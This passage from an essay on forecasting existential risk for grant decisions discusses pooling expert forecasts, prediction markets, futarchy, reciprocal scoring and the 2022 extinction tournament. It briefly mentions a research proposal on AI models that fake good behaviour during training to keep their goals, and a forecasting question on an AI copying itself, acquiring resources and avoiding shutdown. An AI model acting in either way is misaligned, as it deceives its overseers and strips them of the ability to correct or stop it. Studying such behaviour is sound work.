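where s is the log odds of the starting point and m is the average log odds of the forecasts. With a = 1.5, the five forecasts give 0.18% if people started from 50%, 1.7% if they started from 1%, and 5.3% if they started from 0.1%. That is a thirtyfold range from the same answers. Hanea and colleagues mention a method that moves forecasts away from the base rate but note that the base rate is usually unknown, and it certainly is for existential catastrophe. The right exponent is uncertain too. On Metaculus an exponent of about 1.5 improved the scores, but 2.5 made one of the two measures worse, and forecasters there have since become less underconfident. A funder would do better not to extremise forecasts of catastrophe.

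### Weights from test questions

The means so far count every forecaster equally. A weighted arithmetic mean multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results, with the weights summing to 1. If the funder gave the five forecasters weights of 30%, 30%, 20%, 10% and 10%, perhaps because the more optimistic ones had better track records, the arithmetic mean would fall from 5.3% to 2.9%. The weighted geometric mean raises each person's odds to the power of their weight and multiplies the results. With the same weights, it would fall from 1.4% to 0.7%.

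When experts have no track record, researchers can create one with test questions. The best-known method is Roger Cooke's classical model, which Colson and Cooke (2018) describe in *Expert Elicitation*. Alongside the questions of real interest, experts answer questions from their own field whose answers the researchers know or will soon learn. For each quantity, they give a median and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. Over ten questions, about one true value should fall outside the expert's range. An expert who misses three may just have been unlucky, since an expert with accurate ranges would miss three or more 7% of the time, but would miss five or more only 0.2% of the time.

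That kind of probability serves as the expert's accuracy score. The researchers multiply it by a score for how narrow the expert's ranges are, because anyone can be accurate by giving very wide ranges. Accuracy scores vary far more between experts than narrowness scores do, so narrow ranges can't make up for poor accuracy. Experts below an accuracy cutoff get no weight, and the others are weighted by their combined scores. In the funder's panel, excluding the person who said 20% would cut the arithmetic mean to 1.65%, a bigger effect than most changes to the weights would have.

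In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) tested the model on questions they had not used to set the weights. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of 49 studies. This is strong evidence that some experts are consistently better than others at judging quantities in fields such as volcanology and food safety. Cooke adds in *Resources*, a research institute's magazine, that good forecasting doesn't correlate with citations or status, so a funder can't set the weights from people's CVs.

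The classical model is harder to apply to the risk itself. Experts in the 49 studies estimated quantities, and Hanea and colleagues point out that reliably scoring experts on the probabilities of events takes many more test questions. An AI expert might also predict next year's benchmark scores well but know little about the chance of extinction.

Asking for ranges is useful even without weights, especially for quantities with no upper limit, such as dollars per basis point. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The experts' medians averaged 533, but Cooke and colleagues came close to 200 by pooling the experts' whole distributions and taking the median. They also warn against averaging the ends of people's ranges. If one expert says 0 to 1 and another says 10 to 11, averaging gives 5 to 6, which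 both experts consider very unlikely. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) finds that errors in single-number forecasts can be so extreme that their average never converges, and that adding experts makes the problem worse.

### Pooling effects person by person

A funder mostly wants to know how much an intervention changes the risk. Even a sensible rule for combining forecasts can give a wrong estimate of that change if the funder applies it at the wrong stage. Suppose three people each forecast the risk with and without the testing law.

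| Forecaster | Risk without the law | Risk with the law | Effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 1% | 3 |
| B | 3% | 2.9% | 0.1 |
| C | 2% | 1.9% | 0.1 |
| Median | 3% | 1.9% | 0.1 |

The median risk is 3% without the law and 1.9% with it, which suggests that the law removes 1.1 percentage points, but nobody on the panel gave that estimate. Two of the three think it removes 0.1 points, which is also the median of the individual effects, so subtracting the medians makes the law look eleven times as effective. The two medians come from different people, B and C, so the difference between them partly reflects how far B and C disagree about the baseline.

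The solution is to ask the same people both questions, calculate the difference between each person's two answers, and then pool the differences. Readers can't do this when a report gives only the two medians. The AI Pathways workshop published only the medians of its conditional forecasts, so its 23-point gap for API restrictions may not match any participant's view.

With arithmetic means, the order of the steps doesn't matter, because the difference between the means always equals the mean of the differences. Here both are 1.07 points. That is close to the misleading 1.1, but the individual effects show that almost all of it comes from A. A funder who thinks each of the three is equally likely to be right should use 1.07, while one who suspects that A misread the question should use something nearer 0.1. The geometric mean of odds can't be used to pool the effects, because an effect can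 be zero or negative.

Each person's factors should also be multiplied together before averaging across people, even with arithmetic means, because averaging each factor first can give a different answer. Suppose one person puts the baseline risk at 10% and thinks a project would remove a tenth of it, while another puts the risk at 1% and thinks the project would remove a hundredth. Multiplying first gives reductions of 1 and 0.01 percentage points, with a mean of about 0.5. Averaging each factor first gives 5.5% × 5.5%, or about 0.3 percentage points.

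### Shared errors

Panels often exchange views before giving their final answers. In the Delphi method, as Colson and Cooke describe it, experts give estimates and reasons, see each other's, and revise their own over several rounds, ideally moving towards consensus. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) doesn't require agreement. Each person researches the question and gives an anonymous estimate with lower and upper bounds. The group then sees everyone's numbers and reasons, discusses why they differ, and considers arguments for the opposite conclusion. Each person then makes a second anonymous estimate, and the organisers combine these second estimates using a formula.

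Discussion can correct misunderstandings and spread useful facts, but it can also spread mistakes. Pooling works because one person's error tends to cancel another's, and errors that everybody shares don't cancel. If each of n forecasters has an error with variance σ², and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, then

variance of the average error = σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

If errors are independent, ρ is zero and the variance is σ²/n, so 30 people are much better than one. With ρ = 0.5, the variance for 30 people is 0.52σ², about the same as for two independent forecasters. Even a thousand people would do no better than two independent forecasters, because half of each person's error variance comes from an error they all share.

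Suppose a typical forecaster's odds are wrong by a factor of ten. The average log odds of 30 independent forecasters would typically be wrong by a factor of about 1.5. If the forecasters' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the factor would be about 5. The spread of their answers wouldn't show the shared error, because it moves every answer in the same direction.

Many people who work on existential risk read the same reports, attend the same events and know one another's published probabilities. If one researcher spends a year on a model of AI risk and arrives at 10%, eight colleagues who respect the work but have no time to repeat it may also answer 10%. This may be sensible for each of them, but the funder then has nine identical forecasts that rest on one analysis, and any mistake in it affects all nine. Deference can also give one person's view most of the weight in a panel that is supposed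 to count everyone equally.

Overlapping information is another reason not to extremise. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) shows that the right amount of extremising depends on how much forecasters' information overlaps. If five people all say 60% after reading the same article, their agreement doesn't justify a combined forecast above 60%.

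The correlation of 0.5 is only an illustration. Nobody can measure the real figure for existential catastrophe without outcomes to compare the forecasts with, but it may be lower. Cooke and colleagues cite research on older expert panels in which very few experts had strongly correlated errors. However, those panels dealt with technical quantities, and the experts probably knew less about one another's views than people in the AI risk field do.

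A funder can still reduce the problem by collecting first estimates before any discussion, as IDEA does, and by asking forecasters how much they deferred to others and to whom. Recruiting from different communities helps more than recruiting more people from the same one. Suppose the funder replaces half the 30 forecasters with 15 from a group that relies on different sources. If errors still correlate at 0.5 within each group but not at all between the groups, the panel is worth nearly four independent forecasters instead of two.

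## Can markets and scoring rules reward forecasts about distant outcomes?

No pooling rule can correct for panel members who guess carelessly or say what they think the funder wants to hear. On questions that resolve soon, an organiser can discourage both by paying forecasters for accuracy.

Prediction markets reward forecasters through trading. Suppose a contract pays $1 if the testing law passes this year, and the cheapest one on offer costs 30 cents. Someone who puts the chance at 40% expects to make 10 cents by buying it. As they buy the cheapest contracts, the price rises, and they keep buying until it reaches 40 cents or they run out of money. People who think the price is too high sell, which pushes it down. The price settles where nobody with money to spare sees a profit worth taking, so it can be read as a probability. According to *Collective intelligence in science* (2026), prices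 in both real-money and play-money markets roughly match how often the events happen.

If a market has too few traders, the sponsor can add an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and raises it with every purchase. A common version, designed by Robin Hanson, uses the formula

C = b × ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)),

where y and n are the numbers of "yes" and "no" contracts sold so far and the sponsor chooses b. Each trade costs the change it makes in C. With b = 100, the price starts at 50 cents, and buying 50 "yes" contracts costs about $28 and moves it to 62 cents. The sponsor can lose $69 at most, so a funder can subsidise a small market cheaply.

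A panel can avoid trading altogether with a proper scoring rule, a payment formula under which people expect to earn the most by reporting what they believe. Mandal, Radanović and Parkes (2020), in *The Effectiveness of Peer Prediction in Long-Term Forecasting*, used a version of the Brier score. For a forecast f, it pays 1 − (1 − f)² if the event happens and 1 − f² if it doesn't. Someone who really believes the probability is p can expect

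1 − p(1 − p) − (f − p)².

Only the last term depends on the forecast, and it is zero when f = p. If the maximum payment is $1, someone who believes the probability is 70% expects to earn 79 cents by reporting 70% and 75 cents by reporting 90%. Paying only the winner undermines this incentive to report honestly. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) cites research showing that winner-take-all prizes push people towards extreme forecasts.

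### Interest rates and the end of the world

At 4% interest, a guaranteed $1 in 2100 is worth about 5.5 cents today. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if a catastrophe happens by 2100 trades at 5 cents, and a trader is confident the probability is 1%. The trader can pay 95 cents for the opposite contract, which pays $1 if there is no catastrophe. Its expected payout is 99 cents, a gain of about 4% over 74 years, whereas 95 cents in the bank would grow to about $17. Traders do better by leaving their money in the bank, so the price stays at 5 cents.

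Even if the question closed in a year, the trade would return only 4.2%, hardly more than the deposit would. A price of 5 cents on a rare event may therefore mean that traders think the event has a 5% chance of happening, or that they think it has a 1% chance and have better uses for their money. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, a newsletter from the play-money prediction site Manifold, raises the same problem with markets that run for several years. An exchange can remove most of the problem by paying interest on money held in open contracts.

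Paying interest doesn't solve the problem for extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect on a contract that pays out if everyone dies. The contract is worthless even to someone who thinks extinction is 20% likely, so its price should fall to almost nothing whatever traders believe. The scoring rule fails for the same reason. Forecasters can only receive a payment if humanity survives, and that payment, 1 − f², is largest when f, the forecast probability of extinction, is zero.

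If a catastrophe would leave survivors, the scoring rule can still reward honesty, but the Brier score barely penalizes errors in very small probabilities. With a maximum payment of $1,000, a forecaster who believes the probability is 1% but reports 0.1% loses about 8 cents in expected payment, although the lower figure would make the funder undervalue every grant tenfold.

People can bet on the end of the world by paying the pessimist first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 2030. It is hard to infer a probability from such a bet because the answer depends on what the bettors could earn elsewhere. If both could earn 2% a year after inflation, the bet would break even at about a 35% chance that AI ends the world by 2030. If they could earn 5.5%, it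 would break even at zero. Caplan also has to trust Yudkowsky to pay thirteen years later.

### Letting the price decide

A funder could instead use markets to compare grants by nearer outcomes. For each of the three applicants, it would open a conditional market on whether, say, an AI company or a government adopts the project's work within two years. If the project doesn't get the grant, traders in its market get their money back. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson traces this idea to his 1999 article "Decision Markets". He soon gave the name futarchy to a form of government in which voters would choose the goals and markets would be used to choose the policies most likely to achieve them.

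Refunds make the interest problem worse. Participants in the AI Pathways workshop gave API restrictions a 7% chance of adoption. Suppose a contract conditional on such a policy costs 50 cents but is worth 60 if the policy is adopted. The buyer then has an expected return of 20% if the policy is adopted and gets a refund if it isn't, so the overall expected return is 1.4%. Over a year, a 4% deposit would earn more, even though the contract's price is far too low.

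Any conditional forecast can reflect a correlation rather than a causal effect, as critics of futarchy have argued since at least 2015, when *Prediction Markets are Confounded* came out. Basing the decision on market prices creates another problem, because the decision then reveals what traders have learned. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* illustrates this with two coins, but the example works equally well with two projects, where the funder will back whichever has the higher price. Project A has a 60% chance of success. Project B has a 59% chance of being certain to succeed, and is otherwise certain to fail.

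A is slightly better. But suppose traders expect the truth about B to become public before the funder decides. Anyone who buys the contract on B at 90 cents will make 10 cents if B is good. If B is bad, the contract's price will collapse, the funder will choose A, and the buyer will get the 90 cents back. The contract is therefore worth close to $1, although everyone agrees that B has only a 59% chance of being good.

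In 2025 a Manifold user, Bolton Bailey, ran the coin version as a real market, with the truth about coin B due to be revealed 24 hours before the market closed. B's price rose to about 90%. Another user tried to correct the price by opening more markets, but failed.

Hanson replied that the bias arises only when traders set a price, then new information arrives, and then someone decides. By the time Bailey's market closed, everybody knew what coin B was, so the final prices were right. Hanson advises letting people with inside information trade and announcing the time of the decision just before making it.

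In Dynomight's harder case, each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes immediately and a 1 in 30 chance that the truth about coin B comes out. The decision is as likely to come before the news as after it, and B's fair price before the news is about 74 cents. If the market closes first, this leads to the wrong choice, B. Hanson accepts that prices are biased here even just before the decision, and suggests a separate market before each possible decision time, with "wait" as one of the options. A funder with a fixed grant round can easily follow most of this advice.

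Trading also produces information. Suppose you think a project has a 40% chance of success, and it gets the grant only if its price ends above 50 cents. It makes sense to bid a little over 40 cents, because your bet will stand only if the project is funded, which would mean other people know something encouraging. A commenter on Dynomight's essay replied that this reason disappears once your own bids might raise the price above 50 cents, so the market could still pick the best option even if it misprices the unlikely ones.

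Dynomight also proved that no payout formula based on the trader's price, the final price and the outcome can make everyone bid their true beliefs. The market cancels all bets when the final price is too low, so the formula can't reward a trader's beliefs about those cases. Two people who disagree only about those cases will therefore bid the same.

Later critics argued that traders can create the bias without any outside news. For example, bets on national prosperity might be used to decide whether to build a giant bronze statue. If traders believe the statue will be approved only when the economy is strong, they will pay more for contracts conditional on approval. The higher price then leads to the statue being built, even though it is a waste of money. The problem is smaller for a $10 million grant, because its approval reveals little about the state of the world.

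*Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) also describes a 2010 result by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, who showed that in some decision markets a fully informed trader with no stake in the decision can profit by making a worse option win. Suppose a trader knows that project A has an 80% chance of success and project B a 50% chance, but their contracts trade at 78 and 30 cents. Correcting A's price earns at most 2 cents a contract, while correcting B's earns up to 20 cents if B gets the grant. The trader therefore does best by buying B and selling A until B is ahead. Selling A costs nothing because those trades are refunded when B wins.

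The known remedy is to decide some cases at random. Suppose the funder follows the highest price 94% of the time and otherwise picks at random among the three applicants. The favourite then has a 96% chance of the grant and the others 2% each. The funder also divides each payment by the project's chance of being chosen, so payments for bets on a 2% project are multiplied by fifty. As *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* explains, Yiling Chen and colleagues proved in 2014 that this combination restores the incentive to bet honestly.

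The remedy creates a 4% chance of funding a project with a lower market forecast. If the other two projects are worth a fifth as much as the favourite, the funder loses about 3% of the grant's expected value. Many funders could accept that loss. But because payments are multiplied by fifty, traders must also be able to cover losses fifty times as large.

A simpler design counts only the bets on cases decided by lot and refunds the rest. Traders then tie up their money for a 2% chance that a bet counts. Manipulation also becomes cheap, because an applicant who bets $1 million to push up its own price has an expected loss of at most $20,000 and may win a $10 million grant. Running 1,000 markets of which only one will count, and letting traders use the same money in all of them, would reduce the problem of tied-up money, but manipulation would still be cheap.

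### Paying forecasters to predict one another

If nobody can wait for the outcome, an organiser can compare forecasters with each other instead. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed the following procedure:

1. Recruit people with strong forecasting records and divide them into two teams that can't communicate.
2. Give both teams the same questions, including ones that nobody will ever be able to check.
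3. Take the median of each team's answers.
4. Pay each forecaster more the closer their answer is to the other team's median.

The forecasters can't see the other team's answers, but they know its members are skilled and have the same evidence. So their best guess at what that team will conclude should be their own best estimate of the truth.

Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing with each other can win without doing serious work. In the paper's example, Anna, Bob and Charlie must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three agree. They could all say zero, or 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, none of them gains by being the only one to change their answer. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, and the prize is worth the effort, they have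 to do it too.

Forecasters might also ignore evidence that they think the other team has missed. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of discovering a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Keeping members anonymous makes it harder for friends on opposite teams to coordinate.

The first test compared reciprocal scoring with ordinary scoring on questions that did resolve. In June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including oil prices and Covid cases in India. The ordinary scoring group competed for prizes based on accuracy, the reciprocal scoring group competed for prizes based on closeness to a panel of superforecasters, and a control group entered a random draw. On the main measure of error, where lower is better, the medians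 were −0.53 for ordinary scoring, −0.52 for reciprocal scoring and −0.34 for the control group. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than ordinary scoring.

The 17 superforecasters scored −0.87 on the main measure. Their lead over the reciprocal group was about twice that group's lead over the controls, which suggests that the choice of forecasters matters more than the choice of payment. They also spent about three times as long on the survey.

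The second test, in August 2020, was closer to a funder's problem. Two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated US Covid deaths as things stood and under 13 policies or bundles of policies, each imposed immediately with all else equal. The teams ranked the policies' effects on 2020 deaths very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. They expected the most effective option to be a mask mandate combined with free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order, which would save more than 40,000 lives that year. Later studies supported their forecast that banning large gatherings would do relatively little, but found weaker evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy.

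The forecasters agreed with one another, but their baseline forecasts were too low. Their median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the actual number was about 379,000. For 2021 they expected 110,000, but the country had recorded nearly three times that many by the end of September. A forecaster who privately expected 379,000 deaths in 2020 but guessed what the others would say would have earned more by reporting 280,000. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of 19 participants said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though the differences were usually small.

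The theory behind the method shows where this pull comes from. If a forecaster cares about the truth with weight α and about the prize with weight π, the best report is

(α × own estimate + π × expected answer of the others) / (α + π).

Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk of an AI catastrophe is 1%, expects the other team to say 10%, and gives three times as much weight to winning the prize for matching that team as to being accurate. The forecaster's best report is then 7.75%. A bigger prize encourages more work but also pulls the report closer to 10%. Karger and colleagues avoid this problem in their model by assuming that everyone's evidence is centred on the truth, so forecasters have no shared error.

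That assumption is doubtful for existential risk, where many forecasters rely on the same few analyses. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock nevertheless recommend reciprocal scoring for such questions in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, and it may well be better than paying for nothing. But the choice of target panel can determine the forecast. In the tournament where experts put extinction by 2100 at 6% and superforecasters put it at 1%, a forecaster would say 6% if paid to match the experts and 1% if paid to match the superforecasters. A funder could ask forecasters for their own belief and a prediction of the other team's median, then pay for the prediction but use the belief.

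*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market that can pay forecasters without observing the outcome. Forecasters report one after another, and each sees all the earlier reports. After each report, the market has a small chance of ending, such as 1 in 40. The last ten people receive a flat fee, and everyone else earns money for moving the forecast closer to the final one, so copying the previous forecast earns nothing. The final forecast stands in for the truth because it draws on everyone's evidence. The proof that honest reporting pays best assumes that people share the same prior beliefs and that their evidence is independent, given the true outcome. People who disagree about AI risk often seem to have different prior beliefs.

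Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist Dražen Prelec introduced in 2004, asks people for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. It rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted, so a minority can earn money for an honest opinion. But it relies on people sharing the same starting beliefs, and because it rewards sincerity, it can pay a panel that is sincerely mistaken. Paying on near-term indicators tests forecasts against real events. In *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions*, the indicator for a campaign group was whether a sitting member of parliament signed a public statement. However, this approach pays nobody for being right about whether such signatures make a catastrophe less likely. A funder could pay people to predict the conclusion of a later in-depth investigation, which would tie their reward to a careful judgement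 of that link.

Peer scores can also keep people interested while they wait for the outcome. Mandal and colleagues had 891 online workers forecast 18 events over a week. Daily payments based on agreement with others led people to update their forecasts more often, but accuracy was generally best under plain scoring, with or without daily feedback on rank. A week is too short to show whether such feedback would sustain effort for years.

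### Markets on research and grants

Few real markets have covered research quality, grants or the effects of AI policy. The best evidence comes from markets on replication, which resolve within months. In a 2015 study by Anna Dreber and colleagues, researchers traded on whether published psychology findings would hold up when other teams repeated the experiments, and market prices correctly predicted the result about 71% of the time.

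The closest case to the funder's problem is an experiment by Geodesic, an AI safety startup. In autumn 2025 it invited the public to trade in conditional markets on Manifold for nine research proposals in three groups, and planned to run the proposal with the highest price in each group. One proposal would test whether AI models that fake good behaviour during training keep their original goals. Research has no share price, so Geodesic averaged the forecasts for several yes-or-no outcomes. The mentors could trade, as Hanson advises, but Geodesic declined to choose any projects at random, arguing that the options were too alike for the bias to matter. There seem to be no published figures on trading volume or on whether the chosen projects did better than the rejected ones would have.

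Butter's *futarchy today* (2024) presented plans for conditional funding markets at two cryptocurrency projects, Uniswap and Optimism, in which projects would compete for grants on a measurable outcome. Optimism ran a play-money trial in 2025. Several hundred people made thousands of trades, and their prices greatly overestimated how much money the chosen projects would attract. This may be partly because bets on a project are refunded if it doesn't win a grant, so anyone who correctly bets against a weak project earns nothing if it then loses the grant.

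Manifold users also played a best-of-seven game of rock, paper, scissors, using a market to choose their moves, and won 4–3. The newsletter that reported the result did not present it as a meaningful test, and a player choosing at random would have won half the time.

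## How far apart are experts and superforecasters on the risk itself?

The estimated value of the alignment team's work depends on the baseline risk, which the earlier example assumed was 2%. The largest attempt to collect informed estimates of this risk is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, and most of the experts specialized in AI, nuclear war, biological threats or climate change.

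### The 2022 tournament

Everyone forecast the main risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100, along with a selection of shorter-run questions. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of the world's people within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. The tournament had four stages:

1. Each person forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's answers.
2. Experts joined teams of experts, superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, and everyone revised their forecasts.
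3. The organisers merged the two kinds of team, and everyone revised again.
4. Each team looked at other teams' forecasts and made its last changes.

Participants also had to explain their forecasts, and wrote more than five million words. Karger, one of the organisers, described the incentives in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez. The organisers set money aside to reward accuracy on the shorter-run questions in 2024 and 2030, and paid prizes for the explanations that teammates found most useful. For 2100, they asked participants for their own beliefs and for predictions of what the superforecasters and the experts would say. They rewarded the predictions by reciprocal scoring but paid nothing for the beliefs. The main results are the medians of those beliefs.

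| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid | 0.004% | about 0.004% |

In the rows for AI and nuclear war, the experts are specialists in that subject. Experts and superforecasters agreed almost exactly about natural extinction, where there is a long record of asteroid impacts, so the experts were not simply more pessimistic about everything. The two groups disagreed about dangers that have no such record.

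Four months of argument did little to bring the two groups' forecasts together. In the first stage, the AI experts put the probability of extinction from AI at 6% and the superforecasters put it at 0.5%. That gap of 5.5 percentage points later shrank to 2.6, but the ratio between the forecasts, which matters more in the value equation, only fell from twelve to eight. Karger doubts that persuasion caused even this change, since AI safety was getting more attention in the news at the time.

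Dropout is another possible cause. About 51% of the experts left before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, according to a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Dropout can lower a median even if nobody changes their mind. For example, seven experts who answer 1%, 2%, 3%, 6%, 10%, 15% and 20% have a median of 6%, but if the two at 10% and 15% leave, it drops to 3%. Karger accepts that dropout was a big problem for measuring changes of mind. He is less worried about the final medians, because the people who stayed hardly changed their forecasts and he thinks the leavers wouldn't have changed theirs either. But the leavers may have held different views from the start, which his response doesn't quite address.

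Recruitment is a more serious problem. The organisers wrote to laboratories, think tanks and their own contacts, and picked the experts from about 500 applicants. Another commenter on the announcement quotes the tournament report as saying that 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had been to an effective altruism meetup. Effective altruists look for the most effective ways to do good, and many of them worry about AI, so this probably raised the experts' median. But the most worried experts may have been too busy to spend four months on a tournament, which would have lowered it. Selection probably made the superforecasters' figure too high, since three superforecasters told Karger they weren't joining because they thought the risks weren't real.

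The experts' knowledge of AI is also in question. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, as saying that none of the experts he came across seemed to know much about machine learning. McCluskey saw only a small part of the tournament, though. He also thought that having 59 questions left too little discussion of each one, and Karger now agrees there should have been fewer.

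The wording of the question may affect the estimates more than whether experts or superforecasters answer it. The organisers put the same questions to several hundred members of the public, whose medians were 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction from AI, both between the expert and superforecaster medians. They then showed the same people eight or ten known probabilities of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked again. The medians fell to 1 in 15 million and 1 in 30 million. For AI that is a 600,000-fold drop, compared with an eightfold gap between experts and superforecasters.

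The lower answers are not obviously better. When the organisers removed the lowest examples from the list, several people chose the new lowest one, so they may only have meant "very unlikely". Experts and superforecasters are more used to probabilities and probably less easily swayed, but as of Karger's 2024 interview, nobody had tried the experiment on them.

### What the disagreement rests on

One explanation for the stalemate was that people hadn't spent long enough on AI. So in April and May 2023 the institute brought together 22 people for eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls about AI alone. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Eleven participants were sceptics from the tournament, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were experts concerned about AI risk, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy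 and other effective altruists. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The sceptics' median forecast for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.1% at the start to 0.12% at the end, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed this to the attention AI risk had received since the release of GPT-4, rather than to anything a sceptic had said.

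Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain much of the gap, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well. But the sceptics may have missed part of the concerned group's case. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project noticed that the concerned group began its own account of its position with the claim that survival requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely. The sceptics' account of the same position left out this claim.

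The two sides also had fairly similar expectations of AI over the next few years. The 2022 tournament had found the same. Its experts expected advanced AI by 2046 and its superforecasters by 2060, a small difference compared with their disagreement about risk. They differed much more over the consequences of AI. The experts gave a 25% chance that world economic growth would exceed 15% in some year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. When the organisers asked superforecasters to assume human-level AI by 2070, their median probability of extinction from AI rose only from 0.38% to 1%.

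In the smaller project, both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. But the concerned group's median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, whether killing every human would stay difficult even for a very advanced AI, and how well society would respond.

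The two sides' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer, with the sceptics putting the chance of a very bad outcome from AI at 30% and the concerned group at 40%. Karger takes this to mean that they disagree mainly about timing. That is probably part of it, but the thousand-year question also covered more outcomes, including a halving of the population and a steep fall in wellbeing. Both the longer period and the wider range of outcomes could help explain why the sceptics' forecast rose from 0.12% to 30%.

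The two groups had different ideas of what is normal. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from what happened to large mammals on most continents when humans arrived. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, which the sceptics distrusted as a way to predict the future. One commenter on the project thought this difference was to be expected, because anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen, while a sceptic can point to the historical record. Another replied that long arguments about the future are still usually wrong, and that an argument which fails to persuade careful people with good forecasting records is probably not good enough. A funder who agrees with the second commenter will lean towards the sceptics. But it is hard to see how anyone could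 reach a high probability of something unprecedented without a long argument, so a funder who rejected all such arguments would also miss any real danger that had never happened before.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the tournament report, offers a less flattering explanation. The organisers suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more the further off the prospect of being proved wrong. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only for the distant future, and overestimated how worried others were about it. The first finding could also mean that these participants sincerely believe the danger comes late. The second is harder to explain in another way, but it shows only that they misjudged other people.

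### Questions that would change minds

To see whether events might settle the disagreement, Rosenberg and colleagues asked both sides for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their forecasts of catastrophe. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The concerned group would worry less if nobody had found this by 2030. The sceptics would raise their forecast from 0.1% to 1% if somebody had, but they thought such a finding only about 1% likely. For a typical pair with one person from each side, learning the answer would on average shrink the gap between their forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

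No single question could be expected to do much better, because a person's forecasts have to be consistent:

P(catastrophe) = P(event) × P(catastrophe if event) + P(no event) × P(catastrophe if no event).

A sceptic must consider any event that would win them over very unlikely. For example, if a sceptic puts the risk at 0.12% but would raise that to 20% after a certain event, they can't give the event more than a 0.6% chance, since 0.6% × 20% is already 0.12%.

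To compare questions, the institute uses a measure called value of information, which is how much a person expects the answer to change their own forecast. A formula that fits its published examples starts from entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

H(p) = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p).

H is 0 when p is 0% or 100%, and 1 when p is 50%. The value of a question is the person's current entropy minus the entropy they expect to have after hearing the answer. Dividing this by the current entropy gives the question's value as a share of the maximum, which is the value of learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen.

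In one example, a concerned participant puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and the chance of some reassuring event at 20%. The catastrophe forecast would fall to 6.2% if the event happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. The forecast's entropy is 0.81 now and would average 0.77 once the question resolved, so the question is worth about 5% of the maximum. At least half the people in each group had a question worth 5% to 10%.

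In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way of finding such questions. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters. Each forecast the chance of extinction from AI by 2100, then named an event, at least 10% likely, that would significantly change that forecast. The interviewee could then suppose the event had happened and name a later one. The result is a tree, with a probability on each branch and a new forecast of extinction at the end. The researchers turned the answers into 75 precisely worded questions, and eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their own forecasts of extinction.

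They compared 13 of these questions with the ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two public platforms. Nine of the 13 were worth more than any of the ten. Among questions due to be answered by 2030, those from the interviews were worth nine times as much on average as those from the platforms. The best question overall, about AI causing deaths on a large scale and a weak response, was worth 6.3% of the maximum. The best question from the platforms, about the success of a research programme on aligning very advanced AI, was worth 0.28%. A well-known bet about whether a machine would pass the Turing test was worth no more than that.

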